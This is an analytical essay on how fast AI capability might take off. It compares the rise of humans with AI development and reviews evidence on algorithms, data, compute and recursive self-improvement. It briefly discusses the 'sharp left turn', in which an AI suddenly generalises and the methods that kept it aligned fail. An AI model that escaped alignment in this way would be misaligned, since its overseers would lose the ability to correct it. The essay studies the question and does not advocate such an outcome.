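2. Those changes had enormous effects, and had them quickly by evolutionary standards.
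3. AI developers may come upon a similarly small change.
4. AI capability might therefore jump as well. Forecasters call such a rapid rise a takeoff.

"Quickly" in step 2 is true only on an evolutionary timescale. *Homo sapiens* had modern-sized brains about 300,000 years ago but did not farm for another 290,000 years. Most of the argument is about which change mattered and whether AI could undergo a similar one.

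### Better brains or shared knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the blog posts in which they argued in 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very fast, which they call "foom". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the fuller case that it could:

1. Natural selection improved hominin brains by trial and error, without foresight.
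2. It kept getting large gains. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
3. Humans have never been able to put their gains back into their own brains. Farming, science and computers left our neurons as slow as before.
4. An AI could do this, by rewriting its own methods or running on more hardware.
5. An AI's abilities should therefore grow much faster than human abilities did.

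The conclusion depends on k, the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2. If k is 1.1, each round is 10 percent larger than the last and growth has no limit. Yudkowsky takes k from nuclear physics, where small differences in it have large effects. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. That figure included a few neutrons that atoms release after a delay. Without them, k was 0.9946. If it had been 1.0006 without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

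The fossil dates support step 2. About 1.2 million years separate the last *Australopithecus afarensis* from the first *Homo erectus*, and about 1.5 million separate the first *Homo erectus* from the first *Homo sapiens*. But those intervals measure changes in bodies and brains rather than technology. The longest known toolmaking sequence stayed at seven steps for roughly 1.2 million years while brains grew, so for most of that time bigger brains led to little visible improvement in technology.

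Yudkowsky replies that better brains might leave no trace in population or stone tools. He gives the example of a new type of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. If prey is limited, there may end up being fewer wolves. Hanson responds that there is little reason to believe a theory that cannot be connected to the historical record. Yudkowsky answers that he is making a loose prediction, that AI progress will not look gradual to us, and that this needs less evidence than a precise one.

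Hanson also explains the rise of humans differently, by their ability to save what they learn and add to it. Chimpanzees lose most of what they learn when they die. On this account, farming began once people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place, and industry began once specialists had formed large enough networks. Neither needed a better brain, and the gains spread among many people. Hanson therefore asks whether people now continually lose anything else that they could start to accumulate. If they don't, a jump like the human one is unlikely, and even a large advance in AI would probably spread through the economy instead of staying with one system.

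The last 12,000 years fit Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on brains, since technology sped up while brains were, if anything, slightly smaller than before. However, accumulated knowledge does not explain why farming began in so many separate regions soon after the ice age, while a change in climate does.

Hanson uses Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, as a test case for self-improvement. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that building good tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community.

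Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool makes one task 50 percent better and that task accounts for 5 percent of the team's performance, the team gains 2.5 percent. If the task accounts for half, the team gains 25 percent, which is more likely to lead to further gains. Engelbart could make editing easier but could not improve his team's brains. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree about what happened to Engelbart but disagree about whether an AI's improvements would reach the part of the work that matters most.

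### What evolution selected for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that AI progress will probably be continuous, and that the human case is a poor guide to it:

1. Natural selection favors whatever helps individuals leave offspring, and it cannot look ahead.
2. Skill at technology or culture did little for an individual ape. Passing on knowledge mostly benefits others, often much later.
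3. A simple change that made apes far better at culture could therefore go unselected for a long time, then have huge effects once conditions rewarded it.
4. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they should find such changes earlier, while the effects are still small.
5. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise fairly smoothly.

Smooth progress could still be very fast. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly five times today's rate.

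Stone tools give some support to step 2. A sharp flake worked almost anywhere, and the knappers at Jaljulia rarely used prepared cores although they knew how to make them. The best evidence for step 5 comes from modern technology. In the AI Impacts survey, trends in how well a product did its job had no very large jumps. Christiano expects this pattern, but the survey had only six such trends.

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a difference between evolution and AI development does not by itself make AI progress smooth. Natural selection changes a few genes at a time, and it still produced a mind that could do physics, chemistry and metallurgy. This suggests that a small change in design can produce ability in many fields at once, regardless of what the design process optimizes for.

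The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and reduced it to two questions:

- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? Ngo gives this a 50 percent chance.
- Will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs? Ngo gives this 30 percent.

Christiano's argument works only if the answer to both questions is yes. If the answers were independent, the chance of that would be 15 percent, but Ngo considers the questions closely linked and the numbers very rough. Writing the essay moved Ngo only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

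Ngo also gives a probability that each of three explanations is the main reason other species lack advanced culture:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not much use without better general and social skills | 40% | Ability could jump once those skills are good enough |
| Natural selection did not directly favor it | 45% | Christiano's argument holds |
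| It is too complex to evolve without those skills | 15% | Some abilities could come quickly once others are in place |

The idea that culture is of little use below a threshold comes partly from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately learners copy. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, an average of 1/(1 − p) people will have the skill before it is lost, counting the one who started it. That is 10 people at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so a small gain in accuracy makes a skill last much longer. But some skills are easier to copy than others, so as copying improved, a species might cross the threshold for one skill after another, and its culture as a whole could still grow gradually.

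Ngo argues against the idea that selection missed culture. Chimpanzees and other animals help each other, often starting with relatives, and teaching could have spread in the same way if it had been useful enough. The archaeological record is not enough to decide between the three explanations, because each predicts a long period of simple tools.

On the second question, Ngo gives an example of a good idea being neglected: AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

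How much a neglected idea matters depends on whether ideas and computing power are complements. If they are, an idea that arrives late, when computing power is plentiful, causes a bigger jump than it would have earlier, because it puts latent capacity to use. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and, like evolution, get abilities they never selected for.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that Ngo was comparing the wrong things. Shah argued that evolution was never selecting for culture, whereas developers who keep the most useful systems would be selecting for usefulness, even if they did so clumsily. Ngo accepts that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, which would make its economic effects more gradual.

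### What each generation loses

In a 2023 essay against the analogy between the rise of humans and AI, Pope estimates that a brain makes over a billion updates for every step of genetic evolution. Culture would then change about 100,000 times faster than genes, even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned. Pope concludes that human abilities jumped because each generation stopped losing nearly everything the previous one had learned.

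Pope thinks AI training does not discard learning on that scale, because developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than millions of short-lived ones. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the computing power that went into earlier models would add only about 11 percent to the newest model's total. Pope therefore sees no untapped source of learning that could produce a jump like the human one.

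The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one generation of natural selection. It also fits the Stone Age evidence poorly. Paige and Perreault think hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, but the longest toolmaking sequence has gained only 11 steps since then, or one every 55,000 years (about every 2,700 generations). Either people passed on much less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, or something else slowed progress. In Henrich's model, for example, a small group can lose skills through poor copying as fast as it gains them.

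The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the biology behind this argument. Many animals pass on what they have learned, through teaching and imitation, and some leave behind physical changes such as beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity to imitate. He argues that if passing on more learning had been such an enormous advantage, it should have evolved long before humans.

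Kulveit suspects that some other change came first, perhaps language or the point when culture began to evolve by itself. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits gives an ape a large advantage. The apes could easily have transmitted that much information, but they lacked the right string, so the change would be sudden when one of them found it. If the rise of humans was similar, jumps in AI would be more plausible.

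Pope replied that the channels other animals use to pass on knowledge are full, so they raise the level of knowledge but not its growth rate. A chimpanzee group that always passes on ten techniques stays ten ahead of a group that passes on none, while a human group that adds one technique per generation is 100 ahead after 100 generations. Kulveit answered that the channels are not full, and animals don't pass on more because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

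Other apes' technology looks fixed at one level, as Pope says, and so do the 300,000 years of Oldowan tools at Namorotukunan. But the lack of change doesn't show whether each generation was already passing on as much as it could or had nothing new to pass on.

Children did far better than chimpanzees on Herrmann and colleagues' social-learning tests, which suggests that apes are less able to imitate than Kulveit thinks. Kulveit objects to this kind of evidence because humans have been adapting to culture for perhaps 10,000 generations. A chihuahua is much tamer than a wolf, but that doesn't mean its ancestors became dogs because they were already unusually tame. Children's talent for copying could similarly be a result of culture rather than its original cause.

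Kulveit and Pope also disagree about AI itself. In 2023, if a user explained a new idea to GPT-4, the model did not retain it in the next conversation. Kulveit sees this loss as obvious waste. It may also answer Hanson's question about what people now lose but could start to accumulate.

### Whether one jump is evidence for another

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's claim that human evolution gives no evidence about jumps in AI. He imagines a world in which civilization developed over millions of years through small, steady gains. People in that world would surely think a jump in AI less likely, he argues, so our actual history should make one more likely.

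Bayes' rule shows where they differ:

odds afterward = odds before × P(human jump if jumps are a general tendency) / P(human jump if they are not)

In a reply, Pope puts both probabilities close to 1, arguing that so much learning was lost during evolution that the human jump was almost certain once culture could preserve some of it, whether or not jumps are common elsewhere. The ratio is then about 1, so the odds barely change.

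But dismissing the human case as evidence requires near certainty about why the human jump happened. Suppose Pope's explanation has an 80 percent chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, a human jump had only a 20 percent chance of happening without a general tendency. The overall probability of a human jump without a general tendency is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the jump raises the odds of a general tendency by 19 percent. If Pope's explanation has only a 50 percent chance of being right, the odds rise by 67 percent. On these numbers, the human case is weak evidence for a jump in AI.

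Mowshowitz also argues that AI already has a close equivalent of culture. AIs that do AI research would be like humans working out how to train other humans, and AIs that look for useful training data would be like parents and teachers preparing lessons. Many copies working at machine speed might speed up research by orders of magnitude.

Pope had named both as ways that AI could take off quickly, but expects a smaller relative jump than culture produced. Pope also distinguishes fast progress from a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes more general and the methods that had kept it aligned with human goals stop working. Mowshowitz and Pope could agree on what happened to early humans and still disagree about how much AI researchers would speed up progress.

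### A learning algorithm no one has found

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes puts the cause back in the brain, but in how it learns rather than its size. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues as follows:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units and uses more or less the same learning algorithm throughout.
2. The human genome is small and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, so the algorithm must be fairly simple.
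3. Brains of this one design invented farming, science, computers and rockets.
4. Large language models lack this algorithm, and no one has yet worked out how it operates.
5. Once an AI that uses it begins to look impressive, superintelligence could follow after no more than about 30 person-years of research, and within two years.

Byrnes challenges people who expect smooth progress to name the rate-limiting factor that would keep this new kind of AI from superintelligence, even once it can do impressive things and has had hundreds of person-years of work.

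In an earlier essay, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes argues that Pope explains only part of human progress. People have to come up with ideas and pass them on, but they also have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them. Without that selection, passing on more ideas mostly spreads more nonsense. Similarly, skill rises in Henrich's model only if learners can recognize whom to copy. The need for selection also helps explain why accurate copying might not have been enough for early toolmakers.

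Byrnes also offers evidence that human brains do more than absorb what others know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Because they created it together, the case does not show what a single brain could achieve.

People with brains of modern size and shape went at least 25,000 years without farming, probably because they lacked accumulated knowledge, enough people to learn from, or a stable climate. A powerful learning algorithm was not enough by itself, which weakens the use of the brain as proof that a good algorithm quickly leads to everything else. The delay does not refute Byrnes's forecast, however, because an AI could start with everything humans have written down and so might not have to wait as they did.

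Byrnes noted in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. It has since done so, but Byrnes had allowed for rapid progress in mathematics, where software can check whether a proof is correct. The harder test of Byrnes's view is whether language models can make similar progress in fields such as business or military strategy, where no such check exists.

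### Disagreements about the past and about AI

Each position combines a claim about human history with a claim about AI:

| | About the past | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Selection kept producing large gains in intelligence | AI can use its gains to improve its own design |
| Hanson | Saved knowledge made the difference | Most gains will spread through the economy |
| Christiano | Evolution did not select for technology | Developers select for usefulness throughout |
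| Ngo | Culture may have been little use below a threshold | Developers may overlook simple improvements |
| Pope | Culture ended an enormous waste of learning | AI training has no comparable waste |
| Kulveit | Other animals also passed on learning, so the cause is unclear | AI still learns very inefficiently |
| Mowshowitz | The human jump did not have to happen as it did | AI research by AIs would resemble culture |
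| Byrnes | A simple learning algorithm made the rest possible | Developers have not found that algorithm |

Archaeology can test only the claims about the past, and its evidence is strongest against the idea that better brains soon led to better technology. Paige found no significant difference in complexity between Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* toolmaking before the end of the ice age, although some people in this debate say that Neanderthal toolmaking stagnated for 500,000 years while that of *Homo sapiens* accelerated.

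The record fits a combination of Byrnes's view and Hanson's. The human brain may have had capacity that yielded little until people had accumulated enough knowledge to use it well. If so, both views are partly right about the past, but their forecasts still depend on what AI lacks now.

Humans had the brain first and built up the knowledge later, while AI developers began with a vast store of human writing. Finding a better learning algorithm could cause a sudden jump if that is the missing complement, but it might change much less if AI lacks something else, such as new experimental results.

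The rise of humans is also hard to interpret because it happened only once, and brains, language, culture and population all changed along the way. Farming began independently about ten times, so researchers can compare regions and look for what they had in common, but no other species has built an industrial civilization. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the most impressive gains in intelligence all come from a single species. He also notes a bias in the evidence, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result. Our existence is therefore weak evidence of how easily evolution produces minds like ours.

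A single case is weak evidence, as a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. If an outcome has occurred in s of n cases, and nothing else is known, the chance that it occurs in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One jump in one case therefore raises the estimate from 1/2 to only 2/3, and even that assumes AI development is another case of the same kind.

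## Algorithms, data and computing power as limits on AI progress

The rise of humans happened only once, but AI research has several cases in which a method did little for years and then succeeded. These cases have exact dates, and in some of them researchers can test by experiment which input was missing.

### Why neural networks had to wait

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, the method that still trains such networks:

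1. Show the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and let it produce an answer.
2. Measure how far the answer is from the right one.
3. Work backward through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Repeat with many more examples.

Over the next 26 years, neural networks had a few practical uses, such as reading handwritten checks, but most AI researchers preferred other methods. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won a contest for recognizing objects in photographs. Its top five guesses left out the right label for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The AlexNet paper helped start the deep learning revolution, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025).

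Two things that made backpropagation more useful had arrived since 1986. One was ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that provided 1.2 million training examples. The other was graphics processors, chips designed for video games that could do many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which two graphics cards finished in under a week. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1986, could do at most 1.9 billion operations a second, so it would have needed more than eight years.

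Backpropagation was therefore latent capacity. AlexNet also used other old ideas, along with newer techniques that sped up training and stopped the network from simply memorizing its examples. Because AlexNet combined the data, the chips and these techniques, its success does not show which of them had been the rate-limiting factor.

### Datasets, algorithms and hardware

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that data was usually the missing input. He compares six well-known advances with the dates of the algorithm and the dataset behind each:

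| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet comes close to people at classifying objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
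| **Average** | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages are right, but the two columns use different kinds of date. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from the first publication of the basic idea, although most of the systems used a later variant. He dates Watson's data from a 2010 update. Wikipedia, one of Watson's sources, had existed since 2001, and counting from then would make the gap ten years instead of one.

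Data would tend to look like the last ingredient even if new data made no difference, because people replace datasets often. If a better one comes out every three years and researchers always use the newest, the average gap between a dataset's release and a breakthrough will be about a year and a half. Computer chips are also replaced often, but the comparison leaves them out. Deep Blue ran on chips built specially for chess, so hardware is at least as likely to have been the last ingredient as the collection of 700,000 grandmaster games.

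A sample of six famous successes also leaves out large datasets that led nowhere and advances that needed no dataset. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself. Computing power took the place of data from human games, with thousands of chips generating far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

Wissner-Gross also suggested that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to pass standardized exams within a few years, given the right data. Language models later passed such exams, but they used the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone used in 2016.

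Some software methods may become practical only with better hardware, and programmers may then find them quickly. Jacob Cannell draws this lesson from video games in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Each new generation of hardware could run old games faster, but programmers often got more out of it with methods that had been impractical before, and they did not take decades to find them. They reached the limits of the old Atari consoles long ago, and Cannell doubts that any programmer could make one run a modern game engine. He therefore thinks it unlikely that AI software will suddenly improve by many orders of magnitude on existing chips.

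AlexNet fits this pattern fairly well, since it came about five years after Nvidia made its graphics cards easy to program for other purposes. But game programmers know what they want and can see at once whether a trick works. Finding a new way for machines to learn may be much harder, and failing to find one so far doesn't show that none exists. If Cannell is right, gains from better software should depend on how much hardware is available, which researchers can test.

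### Separating better methods from bigger computers

AI companies have improved their methods and their computers at the same time, so a new model's performance alone does not show how much each contributed. Researchers separate the two by asking how much more computing power an old method would need to match a new one. If the new method gets the same result with a tenth of the operations, it is a tenfold gain in efficiency.

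Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model to data from hundreds of published models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They trained small networks with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more computing power each needed to reach the same performance.

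Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain each. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from all the improvements together was only 7.9-fold, because their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain for small networks was under 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on size. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. A Transformer can process a whole passage at once. At an easy performance target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer, but at a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of computing power in use in 2023:

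| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between network size and amount of training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| **All together** | about 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and computing power are therefore complements, as Cannell's argument would suggest. Measured progress in algorithms can thus continue even when no one invents anything. Suppose a method's advantage over an older one grows with the cube root of computing power. The computing power used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage would grow by about 60 percent a year.

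The result also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, in which only part of the network handles each word. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from very small networks. The largest had 29 million weights, while leading models have many billions. Little research exists on how best to enlarge an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap. When the team varied the difference between the two trends by 25 percent, the two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain. Ho's estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the estimate of 3,360, and better data might explain part of the difference.

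Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The newer text gave a 12-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

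Combining the newest recipe with the newest text gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is less than the 44-fold gain implied by multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. The choice of tests also matters. A collection that included computer code, patents and scientific papers did worse than an older one made only of web pages, perhaps because the tests had little to do with the extra material.

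Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it went into preventing failures when training very large networks, so its main benefit was to make more computing power usable, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. Most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web pages, and sorting a fixed stock of text more carefully eventually stops helping.

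These results have changed what "algorithmic progress" seems to mean. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* criticizes forecasters for applying the term to everything that computing power does not explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better data and a few changes that depend on scale. It says different assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

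Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. On this account, progress was limited first by a shortage of ideas, then by computing power, and now by ideas again. The Transformer complicates this division because researchers found it in the age of research, but its advantage kept growing with scale. An idea that looks weak on a small computer may work well on a large one, so a shortage of chips could delay the discovery of good ideas as well as their use.

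### Whether AI researchers would still need more chips

If AI systems could do AI research, better software would let a company run more of them on the same chips, and these additional systems could improve the software further. Forecasters disagree about whether this loop could speed up progress without more hardware.

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the case for a rapid loop with an example from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and doubling the quality of AI software by then takes 4 million years of one researcher's work. A tenth of the computing power used to train the AI might be enough to run 100 million copies of it, which would do that work in weeks.

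Skeptics reply that most of the copies would soon be waiting for experiments to finish or for factories to make more chips. The blog compares this to bringing the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome, where people would first have to develop whole industries to make the parts. Davidson's model allows for such limits by setting r at −0.5 in the production function. With equal weights, as in the earlier example, an unlimited supply of researchers could raise output at most fourfold. The full model still leads to a rapid takeoff under most settings.

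Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates of this limit both come from how four AI companies responded to changing prices. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies shifted their spending toward it. Buyers do that when one input can easily replace another, so the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was high, at 2.58.

But the leading models were also growing, so experiments at close to their size became more expensive, and the cost of each rose faster than wages. When computing power is measured in such experiments, the companies were spending a larger share on the input whose price was rising, presumably because they could not do without it. The same spending records therefore produced a second estimate near zero.

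The earlier equation for invention shows why the difference matters. In that equation, technology increased each year by g × p^c × A^f. Here, A can stand for the quality of AI software and p for research effort. Once AI can do the research, the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run rises in proportion to A.

- If researchers can replace computing power, research effort also rises with A. The yearly increase is then proportional to A^(c + f), and growth explodes if c + f is more than 1.
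- If researchers and experiments are strong complements, a fixed set of chips limits research effort. Growth explodes only if f alone is more than 1, but in that case a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion.

The data are not enough to determine which estimate is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the second estimate is slightly below zero, which is impossible in the model, though it could be below zero by chance. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which describes their earlier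 findings as inconclusive.

Tasks that only people can do might limit research even if chips were unlimited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the ceiling:

highest possible research output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers working alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how many times human output the ceiling would be:

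| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

The last few tasks to be automated matter most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, going from automating half of all tasks to 90 percent raises the ceiling on output 25-fold, and going from 90 to 99 percent raises it another 100-fold. A company could therefore see only modest benefits from AI for years and then very large ones, even if the AI improved steadily.

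In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Both figures are subjective judgments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of training data would slow such a process but not stop it.

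Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the loop is now by multiplying the strengths of its three links: research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. If the product is above 1, progress can keep speeding up without adding people or chips.

Researchers have measured AI capability with an index that combines many test scores. For AI progress to sustain itself by speeding up AI research, each extra point on the index would have to make that research 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, so this feedback loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. They also find signs that it is getting stronger. The 9 percent estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research as a whole.

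### What happened when proofs and code became cheap

Mathematics and software show what can happen when AI makes one kind of work plentiful. In mathematics, the results came very quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. These included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 using the company's internal models.

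Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since the 19th century, and the proof needed no new laboratories or materials. Progress was limited by the skill and time it takes to find a proof, which AI made cheap. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Checking can be cheap too, and 42 percent of the results came with a complete, computer-verified proof.

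A good list of problems may have been another complement. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected the problems Paul Erdős had posed and worked out what the unclear ones ought to mean. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site, though some of the solutions were years old and people had only just found or confirmed them.

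Good problems may now become scarce too. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warns that people are mining them like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can make up new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few of them would teach mathematicians anything.

The time people need to understand new results may also limit progress. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, but expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas in them. If people have to do this themselves, a sudden supply of proofs will affect technology only as fast as they can understand it. Aaronson notes that they could also leave the understanding to AI.

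This kind of delay is clearer in software, because software passes through several stages before anyone uses it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

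| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In the earlier two-input formula, that would make r −3, and even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent if human effort stayed the same. Their model has more stages than this formula, so the match between 26 percent and the observed 30 percent is partly luck.

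Total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces the study examined, although developers launched more apps. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, for which they do not need to find customers.

To see how the limit moves, suppose a new feature takes 10 days to write and 10 days to review and release. At first, halving review and release time would cut the total by 25 percent, from 20 days to 15. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls to 11 days. Making the writing ten times faster again would save less than a day, but halving review and release time would now save 5 of the 11 days, or 45 percent.

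AI progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help AI companies most with research that is cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network, which takes expensive experiments to test. The easier work also has limits, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could therefore slow when the harder work holds it back, and speed up again if AI gets better at that work too.
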